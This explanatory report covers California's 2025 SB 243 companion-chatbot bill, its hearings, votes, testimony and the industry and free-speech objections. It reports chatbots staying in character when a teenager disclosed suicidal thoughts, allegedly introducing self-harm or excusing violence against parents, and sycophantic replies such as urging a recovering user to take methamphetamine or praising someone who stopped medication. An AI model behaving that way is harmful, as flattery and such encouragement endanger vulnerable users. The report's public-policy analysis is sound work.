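# The 2025 California Committee Hearings on SB 243, the Companion Chatbot Bill

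## The bill and the hearings it went through

SB 243 is a California law about companion chatbots, AI systems that people talk to as friends, confidants or romantic partners. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced it on 30 January 2025. Three committees in each house of the Legislature approved it between April and August. Amendments narrowed it in September, and the Governor signed it on 13 October. Padilla's district includes Chula Vista, the Imperial Valley and San Diego, according to his office. He is not Alex Padilla, who represents California in the United States Senate. *CA SB243* (2025), a page on the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists six other sponsors, all Democrats like Padilla, including Senator Josh Becker, the joint author.

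Companion chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to converse in plausible human language. ChatGPT and Gemini use the same technology, but they are general-purpose models and, unlike Replika and Character.AI, are not marketed as companions. Users of companion apps pick a ready-made character or invent one, and on some apps they can pay $10 to $20 a month for more control over its looks, traits and voice. Replika charges for certain kinds of relationship, such as partner or spouse. *Companion chatbots* (2025), the staff report on the bill for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, puts Character.AI's audience at more than 20 million people, who spend an average of about two hours a day on it. Staff took those figures from a statistics website, not from the company.

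From the first hearing on, the case for the bill drew on the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed a wrongful-death lawsuit in the federal court in Orlando that October. She alleges that he withdrew from his ordinary life while having highly sexualised conversations with a chatbot named after a television character, and that he told it openly about his suicidal thoughts. According to Senator Steve Padilla's office, she also claims that the company used addictive design features to lure him in. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2025), relied on Associated Press and New York Times reports of the lawsuit for its account of these allegations.

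### What the bill required of operators

The committees considered different versions of the bill. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), a page in the Californian news organisation's legislative database, reproduces every version. The January bill dealt mostly with minors and covered only characters that users had created. It contained no suicide protocol or right to sue, and it required operators to count the suicide attempts and deaths of minors whose suicidal thoughts they had detected. Padilla rewrote the bill before any vote. On 24 March he dropped the counts of attempts and deaths and added the protocol and the right to sue. Four days later he extended the remaining duties to users of every age and replaced "chatbot" with "companion chatbot". The main duties then stayed the same until September.

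This text defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that a person can address in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like responses, and that "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". That capability includes having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over many conversations. The only exception is for bots that do only customer service. An operator is whoever makes a platform with such chatbots available to users in California. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker intended or advertised, so a general-purpose model could fall under it. Much of the later argument with the technology industry came from the words "capable of".

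The first duty, on design, required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, and from encouraging users to engage more, use it more or respond more often. Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee called the first part by its psychological term, a variable reinforcement schedule. Slot machines work on the same principle, and players keep pulling because they cannot tell which pull will pay. For chatbots, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of an unprompted "I miss you" sent to a user who has gone quiet. The bill did not define a reward. The part of the duty on engagement was broader than some summaries of it. Assembly Judiciary staff wrote at one point of "excessive" engagement, but the text covered any encouragement to increase engagement.

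Operators also had to display a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot was artificially generated and not human, at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours during it. All users would see this notice, including adults and people who already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Operators had to give all users a separate warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, so they did not need to find out which users were under age.

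The bill barred operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they had a protocol for responding when a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. At a minimum, the protocol had to include a message referring the user to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line, and the operator had to publish the details on its website. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee told members that the protocol must also include "immediate interruption of the interaction". The bill had no such clause, so an operator could have met the written minimum with a referral message and let the conversation continue.

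The bill required operators to report each year how often they had detected suicidal ideation in users and how often a chatbot had itself brought up suicidal ideation or actions. The reports could contain no personal information. They were originally to go to the Department of Health Care Services, but Senate Judiciary Committee staff pointed out that the bill gave the department nothing to do with them. On 21 April, Padilla changed the recipient to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and required it to post the data online. The committee staff also suggested that an *independent* third party conduct the outside audits required by the bill. Padilla added the word "independent" on 3 July, along with a requirement to publish a summary of the results free of charge. The audits had to be "regular", but the bill never specified how often.

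Under the bill, anyone who suffered injury in fact (concrete harm, not just a breach of the rules) could sue for a court order, legal costs, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. The bill gave no public agency the job of enforcing it.

### How a hearing works, and what it leaves on record

Before a California committee hears a bill, the committee's staff write an analysis that sets out existing law and the proposed changes, quotes letters from both sides, adds staff comments and lists the registered supporters and opponents. The bill's author speaks first at the hearing. Senator Thomas Umberg, who chairs Senate Judiciary, explained the rest of the procedure at the start of the 8 April session, as CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025) records. Each side may bring two main witnesses, who get two minutes each. Everyone else comes to the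 microphone and gives only a name, an affiliation and a position, which legislators call "me too" testimony. They can submit further comments in writing. Members then comment or ask questions, the author closes and the committee votes. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows that the Assembly privacy committee ran its 8 July hearing the same way, but also required witnesses to have filed their position in advance.

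These rules strongly affected whose arguments appear in the transcripts. In April, Garcia and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group concerned with children's use of media and technology, spoke for the bill, and Dylan Hoffman of the industry association TechNet spoke against it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had written the most detailed constitutional objection the committee received, but in person its representative gave only a name and the words "respectfully oppose". The spokesman for the California State Association of Psychiatrists was just as brief in support. Both groups' reasons are on record because staff quoted their letters in the written analyses, which are therefore better evidence than the transcripts for the free-speech dispute and much of the medical case. In July the Foundation missed the deadline for its letter, and its representative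 apologised to the committee.

Garcia spoke at both hearings, which matches *Letter to Colleague SB 243* (2025), from Senator Steve Padilla's office, in which Padilla thanked her for joining him "twice this year". Nobody spoke for Character.AI at either hearing, and no senator questioned any witness in April. The transcripts therefore contain Garcia's account of her son's death, but no reply from the company or examination of her account. This is normal because committee hearings are meant to collect positions, not establish facts, but it makes the transcripts limited evidence of what happened in Orlando.

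### The votes

| Date (2025) | Body | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 12–0 |
| 30 April | Senate Health Committee | 8–0 |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 3 June | Senate floor | 28–5 |
| 8 July | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11–1 |
| 15 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 13–1 |
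| 10 September | Assembly floor | 59–1 |
| 11 September | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's amendments | 33–3 |

These are the official counts. Some sources give other figures, partly because a chair can hold the roll open for members who are out of the room. The tally was 8–0 when Senate Judiciary moved on to its next bill on 8 April, and four more senators added their votes later. Late votes may also explain why the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns* gives 7–0 for the Assembly Judiciary vote of 15 July. LegiScan shows four noes for the Senate floor vote in one list and five in another; the official record lists five senators voting no.

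The Senate Judiciary Committee examined speech and liability issues in the bill. Its staff asked whether the rule on rewards restricted what chatbots may express and whether the notices and reports forced companies to speak, and they explained the tests a court would apply to each question. The Assembly Judiciary Committee returned to both subjects in July. Its staff focused on who could sue and on the yearly reports, which they thought might be compelled speech. The Daily Journal reported that Padilla told the committee he was willing to keep working on the First Amendment concerns.

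The Senate Health Committee treated the bill as a public health matter. Its staff reported that suicide was the third-leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 24, and that California's rate for this group in 2023 was 8.9 per 100,000, compared with 13.5 nationally. They also described the existing work of the Office of Suicide Prevention, including a pilot programme in ten counties testing ways to make youth suicides and suicide attempts reportable events. This was useful background because the bill would send the office a new kind of data. None of the figures concerned chatbots, so they cannot show whether chatbots had raised or lowered the number of deaths.

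In the Assembly, the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee focused on the chatbots themselves. Its staff explained how chatbots had developed from scripted menus to language models, and why a system trained to please its users may agree with them when it should not. Staff also concluded that the bill should cover general-purpose models, the issue that mattered most to industry.

The two appropriations committees considered the bill's cost. Each placed it on the suspense file, where costly bills wait until the committee decides on them together, and released it within two weeks. In May, Senate staff thought the Department of Public Health might face significant expense in collecting and posting the data. By August, the department had told the Assembly committee that its existing staff could do the work. The cost to the courts remained unknown because nobody could predict how many people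 would sue. Senate staff estimated that a day of court time costs about $10,500 and added that lawsuits over the bill's constitutionality could increase the total.

No senator voted against the bill in committee, but Alvarado-Gil, Choi, Grove, Jones and Strickland voted against it on the Senate floor. Each Assembly committee had one no vote, from DeMaio in Privacy, Sanchez in Judiciary and Tangipa in Appropriations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) confirms DeMaio's vote and lists three members as not voting. DeMaio gave no reason during the discussion on 8 July, and the vote records for the others contain only names. Sanchez voted for the bill in Appropriations six weeks after opposing it in Judiciary, although the text had not changed, and voted for it again on the Assembly floor, where DeMaio cast the only no vote. Another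 20 of the Assembly's 80 members did not vote on the floor. Because a California bill needs a majority of the whole house, not voting withholds support just as a no vote does.

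## The case for the bill: Megan Garcia, the author and the doctors

Padilla and Garcia made most of the case for SB 243 in person, at the April and July hearings and at press conferences on the same days. No other parent testified at either hearing. Torney of Common Sense Media spoke after Garcia in April, but in July Garcia was the only main witness for the bill. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego's law school registered its support at both hearings.

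### Garcia's testimony

Garcia, an attorney, told the Assembly committee that Character.AI had "sexually groomed my son for months", according to CalMatters' transcript. She said the chatbot had urged him countless times to find a way to be with it. After his death, she discovered that he had told the same chatbot he was considering suicide. It stayed in character and never referred him to a crisis line or told him it was an AI. Garcia called the chatbot "she" throughout, and at one point had to explain whom she meant.

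She blamed the missing referral on design, arguing that chatbots are built to win a person's trust and keep the conversation going, so they aren't designed to refer anyone elsewhere for help. This was too sweeping a claim about chatbots in general, since Assembly privacy committee staff wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect talk of suicide and direct users to crisis services. But those systems helped her practical argument, because they meant the bill would require companion chatbot companies to provide something other AI companies had already built.

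Garcia also said Apple's and Google's app stores had both listed Character.AI as safe for children 12 and over when her son was using it. She said parents do what they can to protect children from known harms, but making companies meet safety requirements is a job for elected representatives. The bill did not address app store ratings, and its closest provision was the warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

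Garcia said her son Sewell "might still be alive today" if a law requiring suicide protocols had existed at the time. She believed SB 243 could prevent other deaths and denied that its supporters wanted to stifle innovation. She told members that Sewell had wanted to build rockets and invent holographic communications, and that he could himself have become "a great American innovator".

Her April testimony had differed in several ways. She told the senators that Sewell had expressed suicidal thoughts to several bots, and that one had asked whether he had a plan. Nobody alerted his parents or the authorities, and the bill would not have required an alert to parents. She praised the suicide protocol, the outside audits and the right to sue, and called the bill a first step. She said the family would have celebrated his 16th birthday a week earlier. She did not mention sexual content or the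 app stores' age rating. Both times, her central point was that her son had disclosed suicidal thoughts and the chatbot had stayed in character without referring him to help.

The published excerpts of the conversations support her on this point. In one exchange, which staff of both committees reprinted from the New York Times, the character objected when Sewell raised suicide but stayed in role and gave him no crisis line. It is less clear whether a chatbot also encouraged his death. Padilla told both committees that one had, while Assembly privacy staff wrote more cautiously of "what appeared to be encouragement". The lawsuit was still pending.

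Character.AI gave its side only through the press. In April, a spokesperson told Pluribus News (*Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots*) that the company took users' safety very seriously and welcomed working with lawmakers. The company said it now gave minors a separate model from adults and gave parents more control over their accounts. Those changes apply to a later version of the product and do not contradict Garcia's account of the one her son used.

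The testimony affected members. Senator Anna Caballero said she did not understand "why we don't just ban the darn thing". She and Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, a doctor and co-author of the bill, said they generally disliked private rights of action but wanted one here. Senator Aisha Wahab thought three hours was too long between reminders and suggested 60 to 90 minutes. She also wanted certain words, such as "suicide", to trigger a crisis message immediately.

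### Padilla's argument

Padilla argued that companion chatbots are dangerous because they seem to care about users but do not. He told the senators that the chatbots work out what a user wants to hear and repeat it back, and that children are especially likely to trust them because they see them as almost human. In April he gave two older examples of unsafe replies. In 2021 a chatbot answered a 10-year-old girl's request for a challenge by proposing a dangerous stunt with an electrical outlet. In 2023 a chatbot advised researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lie to her parents so that she could go away with a 31-year-old man for sex. Neither example involved the long emotional attachment that the bill was mainly about. Padilla left them out in July.

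His claims about loneliness became stronger between the hearings. In April he said that the effects of these chatbots "can be dangerous". In July he said that anecdotal and scholarly evidence showed they did not cure loneliness and were "a dangerous catalyst" for people already struggling. Both times, the only research he named was a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

He also argued that legislators had waited too long to act on social media, and that children should not be "guinea pigs" for testing whether new products are safe. He told the Assembly committee that industries had resisted regulation of alcohol, tobacco and the internet with the same warnings about innovation. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who chaired that hearing, compared the problem to setting a speed limit. A road authority starts low and raises the limit after studying the traffic, he said, whereas chatbots had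 gone on sale first. This argument for acting before the evidence is complete does not depend on knowing how often chatbots cause harm. Lowenthal also claimed that youth suicide had risen 60% in a decade, "undoubtedly" because of technology. That claim does need evidence, and he gave no source. Companion chatbots cannot explain most of such a rise, since his committee's staff dated their popularity to the COVID-19 pandemic.

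Padilla also argued that California had to act because the federal government would not. *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025), published by the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that supported the bill, quotes him as saying that chatbots "exist in a regulatory vacuum" and that there had been "no federal leadership—quite the opposite". It places these words in the July hearing, but they are not in the transcript. He probably said them at that day's press conference, because StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI 'companion' chatbots* (2025) quotes another sentence of the same statement and reports that he said it there.

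None of the existing laws that committee staff listed set rules for what a company must do when a user talks about suicide. Those laws dealt with addictive social media feeds, the design of services for children, and bots that deceive people to sell something or sway a vote. But Garcia was already suing under ordinary wrongful-death law, and a week before the April hearing two US senators had written to Character.AI and other companies to demand information about their safety measures.

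Pluribus News reported in April that legislators in New York, Minnesota and North Carolina had also introduced companion chatbot bills, although Padilla told the Assembly committee that his was "unique in the nation". Some of these bills went further than his. New York's would have required parental consent for minors and blocked them from using the chatbot for three days after any mention of self-harm. Minnesota's would have barred minors from recreational chatbots.

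### Doctors and children's groups

The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, concentrated on the rule against unpredictable rewards. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, the paediatricians wrote that digital products had long used variable rewards to hold users' attention, often at the expense of their mental health and informed consent. They found this more worrying in a chatbot because it is both a tool and a "persuasive agent" that can influence behaviour. Senator Weber Pierson told her colleagues that a pleasing response triggers dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and makes a child want to repeat the experience. Neither the paediatricians, in the quoted letter, nor the senator cited a study of chatbots. They reasoned from what is known about other products, which is a sensible ground for concern but doesn't establish how strong the effect is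 with chatbots.

Common Sense Media objected to the relationship itself. In its letter, the group said that the main function of many AI companions is to foster parasocial relationships, one-sided attachments like those people form with celebrities or fictional characters. A companion chatbot is always available, gives the user its full attention and reflects the user's own beliefs, while friends disagree, have needs of their own and are sometimes busy. The group argued that children who practise on chatbots do not learn to deal with conflict or other points of view, and that people with unmet social needs are the most likely to be drawn in. By this argument, a chatbot could harm a child without ever saying anything shocking. A crisis referral would not address that harm, and only the design rule and, to some extent, the reminders did.

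According to CalMatters' April transcript, Torney told senators that in his group's tests, companion platforms had encouraged testers posing as teenagers to drop out of school, run away and physically harm their parents. The platforms had also helped with plans to bully a classmate or obtain drugs and weapons, and had reinforced delusions. He did not say how many conversations the testers had held or how many went wrong, so his testimony showed that such replies were possible but not how common they were. Torney also said that companions are "not like AI assistants" such as ChatGPT. This was awkward for the bill, whose definition could cover ChatGPT, and industry used the same distinction to argue against it.

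The California State Association of Psychiatrists backed the bill in April, and the California Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry had joined the supporters by July. Weber Pierson said she was glad to see psychiatrists in support, because the effect on vulnerable people's mental health was one of her main concerns.

### The Texas and Belgian cases

Committee staff described two cases besides Sewell Setzer's. The first concerns J.F., a 17-year-old boy with autism in Texas, whose family sued Character.AI. Over six months, according to press reports that staff quoted, he withdrew from his family, lost 20 pounds and began to harm himself. His mother searched his phone and found conversations with many characters. One had raised self-harm as a way of coping with sadness. When he complained that his parents limited his screen time, another said they did not deserve to have children, and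 one suggested that killing his parents could be an acceptable response.

Later retellings simplified this. Assembly privacy committee staff attributed everything to a single chatbot, which they quoted as saying that it was sometimes not surprised by news of children who kill abusive parents and that it had "no hope for your parents". The Transparency Coalition's letter to the committee went further and referred to "a teen trying to kill his parents", but neither staff analysis describes such an attempt. Even without one, the allegation was serious: a platform open to teenagers had sent a boy in visible distress messages that excused violence and introduced self-harm.

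In Belgium, a father of two in his thirties took his own life in 2023 after long conversations about climate change with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow told the press that he came to see the chatbot as a real person and offered to sacrifice himself if it would save the planet. She said it failed to dissuade him and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Because he is the only adult among the three, his case was the best support for Padilla's decision to protect users of every age, which the lawsuits about teenagers could not justify alone.

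The committees learned of all three cases through relatives, lawyers and journalists, and no court had yet decided the facts of the two American ones. The surviving messages can establish what the chatbots said and failed to say. If the messages are as reported, Character.AI's chatbots continued sexual or violent conversations with minors and gave no referral when a boy disclosed suicidal thoughts. It is much harder to show that a chatbot caused a death or a breakdown, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already unwell, and the families could not know what would have happened without it. The three cases also cannot show how often chatbots harm or help people, since they became known because they ended so badly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff acknowledged that, at their best, chatbots may improve a user's social skills or ease loneliness.

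### Research on flattery, loneliness and heavy use

The Assembly analysis cited sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, to explain why a chatbot would go along with a dangerous idea. Sycophancy comes partly from reinforcement learning, a training method developers use to adjust a model towards the replies that receive the best scores. If a reply scores well because a person liked it, the training rewards agreement, even when the person would have been better off hearing "no".

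The most alarming example in the analysis was a chatbot's reply to "Pedro", a fictional taxi driver in a researchers' test scenario who was trying to give up methamphetamine but thought of using it to stay alert at work. The chatbot told him to take a small amount and be proud of himself. Staff presented the reply as a sign of what happens when a chatbot knows a user's habits, and did not discuss how the model had been trained. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the paper the example came from, studied models trained to win users' approval. Its result is a good warning about that training method, but it does not show how an ordinary chatbot on the market would have answered Pedro.

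A second example did come from a product in public use. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, four days after releasing it, because the update had made the model too flattering. When one user reported stopping medication after a "spiritual awakening," the model replied, "I am so proud of you." This shows that a leading company could release a sycophantic model by mistake, and could also notice and reverse the change quickly. Like the methamphetamine example, it is stronger evidence about AI models in general than about companion apps.

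The study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab was the main evidence on loneliness. As Padilla summarised it, people who used chatbots more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. This correlation cannot support his claim in July that chatbots are a "catalyst", because heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both. StateScoop also credited the study with finding that companion chatbots can be more addictive than social media, but in the transcripts of both hearings, Padilla made that comparison as a separate point and gave no source.

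Assembly staff added two results from an article in *Scientific American*. In MIT research, about 12% of users had turned to companion chatbots because of loneliness and 14% to discuss personal or mental health problems. In a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, the small group who treated it as a companion reported more loneliness and less contact with other people, though the survey doesn't show whether the isolation or the companion use came first. Together, these results suggest that any harm falls mainly on a minority of users who are already vulnerable, the group Padilla said he most wanted to protect.

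The number of young people who might be exposed is better documented. A 2025 national survey by Common Sense Media is firmer evidence than the staff's audience figures for Character.AI. Government Technology reports that, of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17, 72% had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. A third used them for social interaction and relationships, including practising conversation, seeking mental health support and flirting. Common Sense Media was campaigning for the bill, and its survey measured use rather than harm. But if even a small proportion of such users come to depend on a chatbot, many children would be affected.

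Padilla hoped the bill would supply some of the missing evidence. He told the senators that annual reports on suicidal ideation would give "more of a complete data set" on how chatbots affect mental health. The reports would have given California its first regular figures on the subject, and a high count of chatbots raising suicide unprompted would have been alarming on its own. However, the bill did not require operators to report how many people used the service or what happened to them afterwards. A company with more users or better detection would therefore report higher numbers even if its chatbot were safer.

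## The objections of industry and civil-liberties groups, and the replies

Two groups opposed SB 243 on almost entirely different grounds. A coalition of trade associations led by TechNet wanted a bill that covered fewer products, cost less to comply with and left enforcement to the Attorney General. Its letter did not mention free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that several of the bill's duties would violate the First Amendment. In the passages that committee staff quoted, EFF did not mention cost or lawsuits.

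TechNet's partners were the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group that works to limit lawsuits. Dylan Hoffman testified for TechNet in April. Robert Boykin, its executive director for California and the Southwest, testified in July and also wrote the coalition's letter to lawmakers. PYMNTS's *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues* dates the letter to 1 July. In CalMatters' transcript of the 8 July hearing, Ronak Daylami of the Chamber said that it and CCIA agreed with TechNet, while Jasmine Vi of the Civil Justice Association and Chao Jun Liu of EFF registered their opposition. CCIA (2025) had announced that its state policy manager, Aodhan Downey, was testifying that day, but Downey does not appear in the transcript.

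No AI company testified on 8 April or 8 July, and the press report of the 15 July hearing quotes only Boykin for the industry. The two Judiciary analyses and the Assembly privacy analysis list neither Character.AI nor OpenAI as a registered supporter or opponent. Character.AI told the press in April that it welcomed working with lawmakers, without taking a side on the bill. Members therefore heard the companies' case only from their trade associations, whose witnesses could not say much about what the bill would change in a particular product.

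### Which chatbots the bill should cover

According to CalMatters' April transcript, Hoffman told senators that TechNet accepted guardrails for chatbots built to imitate human relationships but objected to the bill's broader definition. The bill covered any system "capable of" meeting a user's social needs, without defining social needs or the human-like features that counted towards them. In July, Boykin said that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT could qualify simply because they converse like people or carry context from one interaction to the next. He asked whether a homework helper or a wellness check-in tool would count, and the coalition raised the same question about a mock job interview in its letter. CCIA added tutoring and customer service as examples. The customer-service example was weak because the bill had exempted bots used only for that purpose since the spring.

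Staff answered the letter point by point in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). They took the term "social needs" from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, where it means the drive to belong, usually met by friends, partners and family. A chatbot would meet social needs if it began to fill one of those roles, which a practice interviewer normally would not do. Staff also rejected the objection about memory, writing that any relationship develops through recalling past conversations, so this ability was a proper reason to cover a model.

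The staff's approach dealt with the mock interview but did not fix the bill's wording, which defined a companion chatbot by what it was capable of rather than how it was designed or used. If one user treated a general-purpose model as a friend and another used it to practice for interviews, it would be a companion chatbot for both under the text as written. TechNet wanted to cover only models designed or intended for companionship. Boykin said it had offered such amendments and complained that its attempts at compromise had failed. That test would have been easier for companies to predict but also easier to evade, since a company could market a companion as an assistant. Assemblymember Chris Ward rejected any distinction based on type of product. "It's not about what it is, it's about what it's doing," he said. Padilla promised to keep refining the definitions so that they were not too broad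 and did not leave anyone out.

The coalition also argued that people were much less likely to mistake a general-purpose model for a human, and that it carried less risk than a realistic character. Staff replied that the bill was mainly about attachment, which people can form without mistaking a chatbot for a human. They cited a January 2025 New York Times profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after telling it to play an inattentive boyfriend. Her case shows that a general-purpose model can become a companion, but not that the risk is as high as with a companion app. The survey of ChatGPT users that staff cited found that only a small group used it as a companion.

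Playing down confusion made the notices harder to defend, because they told users only that the chatbot is not human. Earlier in the same analysis, staff had defended the notices by arguing that many bots are hard to recognise. They described a Bland AI bot that agreed to hide from a patient that it was an AI, but the bill exempted customer service bots like that one. The coalition reasonably asked why ChatGPT users needed a reminder every three hours. Its claim that a 2018 law, SB 1001, already made bots disclose their identity was less convincing, because that law covers only deception over sales and votes. It would not help a lonely user who came to believe that a companion was real. A broader disclosure bill, AB 410, was pending, but Assembly Judiciary staff, whose analysis CalMatters reproduces, noted that it would give way to SB 243's stricter rules for companion chatbots.

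### Cost, audits and age checks

The coalition said in its letter that yearly reports and outside audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without making users much safer. Staff answered that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detected messages about suicide and self-harm, so it was reasonable to assume that they tracked how often such messages occurred. Staff conceded that audits might cost money but thought them worthwhile, because otherwise companies would be checking their own work.

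The first answer was an inference about three of the largest developers. Staff did not discuss smaller operators, which might have no such system. The reports also had to state how many times the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and a company that monitors only its users' messages would not have that figure. But the coalition offered no cost estimate. When Assemblymember Liz Ortega asked Boykin on 8 July how much money was involved, he had no number and promised to send one. She said she had heard the cost argument against many similar bills, and that if the industry kept raising "the cost of saving lives" she wanted to see its profits too.

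Ortega had been asking about age verification. The coalition's letter had said that giving disclosures to minors would require platforms to know with certainty which users were minors, and that checking ages was expensive and intruded on privacy. Boykin explained that companies would have to collect and store identity documents. Assemblymember Lowenthal then pointed out that the bill did not require age verification, and called it "stunning" that the letter had objected to the cost. Padilla confirmed Lowenthal's reading of the bill. Staff had already written that platforms would not need to verify ages, because the warning about minors went to every user.

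The objection would have fit the January bill better, since most of that bill's duties concerned minors. CCIA repeated it in its statement of 8 July, but the coalition arguments that staff quoted for the Assembly floor do not include it. The underlying problem was real, because a law that protects only children gives companies a reason to find out which users are children. Padilla had avoided this problem in March by extending the duties to users of every age, but that change also restricted what chatbots could offer adults, and EFF objected to the restriction.

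### Lawsuits over small failures

The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) lists the private right of action as one of the bill's two key issues. The coalition called it an overly punitive way to enforce the law. It said an operator could face liability if a glitch stopped a three-hour notice from appearing. It also argued that private suits encourage confidential settlements, from which other companies learn nothing. It said that if the Attorney General alone could enforce the law, companies could study the judgments and ask for guidance on how to comply.

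Committee staff thought the words "injury in fact" already prevented suits over glitches. They explained in the text on CalMatters that a plaintiff must show harm that is concrete, personal, and actual or imminent. Someone whose mental health worsened after a chatbot failed to give a crisis referral might have a case, but someone who merely missed a notice would not.

Suppose a fault stops one required notice from reaching 10,000 users. If every one of them could claim the $1,000 minimum, the operator would owe $10 million in damages, plus legal costs. On the staff's reading, only users who can prove that the missing notice harmed them have a claim. If three users could prove this, the operator would owe them at least $3,000 in damages, and more if any of them proved a larger loss.

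Staff expected that to happen in almost every successful case, so they thought the $1,000 figure would seldom matter. Their reading is closer to the text than the coalition's, which did not mention the injury requirement. But it does not resolve the worry about settlements. Deciding whether a missing notice made someone's condition worse would require experts and perhaps a trial, and a company might settle to avoid a trial even if it expected to win. Staff did not respond to that point or to the argument for a single enforcer.

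Earlier in the 8 July hearing, Senator Jerry McNerney had given the committee some reason to doubt that the Attorney General could do the job alone. He said the state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, lacked the expertise to handle AI issues, and he asked for a new team there. A week later, the Daily Journal reported, Padilla told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that the state courts were "on the verge of collapse" but that this harm still needed its own remedy.

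### Free speech

EFF's case depends on how courts classify laws that affect speech, which staff explain in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). A law is content-based if officials must examine a message's content to decide whether someone has broken the law. Courts presume that such a law is unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny, upholding it only if it serves a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law need only be narrowly tailored to a significant interest, even if a less restrictive option exists. The right to speak includes a right to stay silent, so laws that compel speech raise the same questions, although courts are more lenient about commercial speech.

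EFF said that the ban on unpredictable rewards and on encouraging engagement was a blanket restriction that would face strict scrutiny. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify preventing all users, "especially adults", from experiencing them in this way. That doubt was reasonable, because the bill's supporters had based their arguments mostly on other digital products. However, strict scrutiny may not apply to the whole ban. A court could judge when rewards arrive without considering their content, so the restriction on unpredictable rewards looks content-neutral. The restriction on encouraging engagement is more likely to face strict scrutiny, because someone has to read a message such as "I miss you" to decide whether it encourages a user to come back.

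EFF accepted that the state probably had a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but criticised the suicide protocol as vague. The bill required a protocol "including, but not limited to" a crisis referral, so an operator that sent the referral could not be sure it had done enough to avoid a penalty. Padilla could have listed everything the protocol had to contain, but that would have dictated more of what a chatbot tells someone in crisis and might have provoked another speech objection.

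EFF's remaining objection was to the warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. It argued that the warning presumed every companion chatbot was risky for minors, when the risk depends on how developers program and train each one. This argument overstated the warning, which was qualified by both "may" and "some". Still, the bill would have required a company that had carefully designed a chatbot for teenagers to cast doubt on it.

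In their July constitutional analysis, Assembly Judiciary staff were most concerned about the bill's annual reports on suicidal ideation. They compared these reports with the ones at issue in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked key parts of a state social media law. That law required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, misinformation and extremism. The court treated the reports as compelled, non-commercial speech about content, applied strict scrutiny, and found that the state could have pursued its aim in less burdensome ways.

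SB 243 would likewise have made companies identify and count speech on a particular subject. Staff feared that a court might see this as a burden on an operator's decisions about what its chatbots should say in sensitive conversations. But they also saw important differences. SB 243's reports were narrower and less frequent, concerned suicide risk rather than politics, and did not require a company to adopt a speech policy or define a controversial category. The last difference is smaller than it looks, because a company must decide which expressions qualify as suicidal ideation before it can count them.

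Staff worried much less about the notice that a chatbot is not human. They expected courts to apply the more lenient test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising. Under that test, a state can require a business to disclose accurate, factual and uncontroversial information if the disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial government interest. No operator disputes that its chatbot is a machine, and preventing confusion among vulnerable users is a substantial interest. Staff thought the notice would probably survive, though a court might ask whether repeating it every three hours was too much. The warning about minors fits this test less well, because whether a product suits teenagers is partly a matter of opinion.

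Staff quoted EFF's objections to that warning, the reward ban and the suicide protocol, but did not assess any of the three provisions. They wrote only that the Legislature had a compelling interest in protecting Californians, especially minors and people in crisis, from manipulative or dangerous AI. EFF had already conceded most of that point on suicide. It objected to the means, and neither Judiciary Committee's staff answered that objection.

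These arguments mostly assume that a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company behind Character.AI asked a federal court in Orlando to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output and its users' right to receive it. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were. She let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

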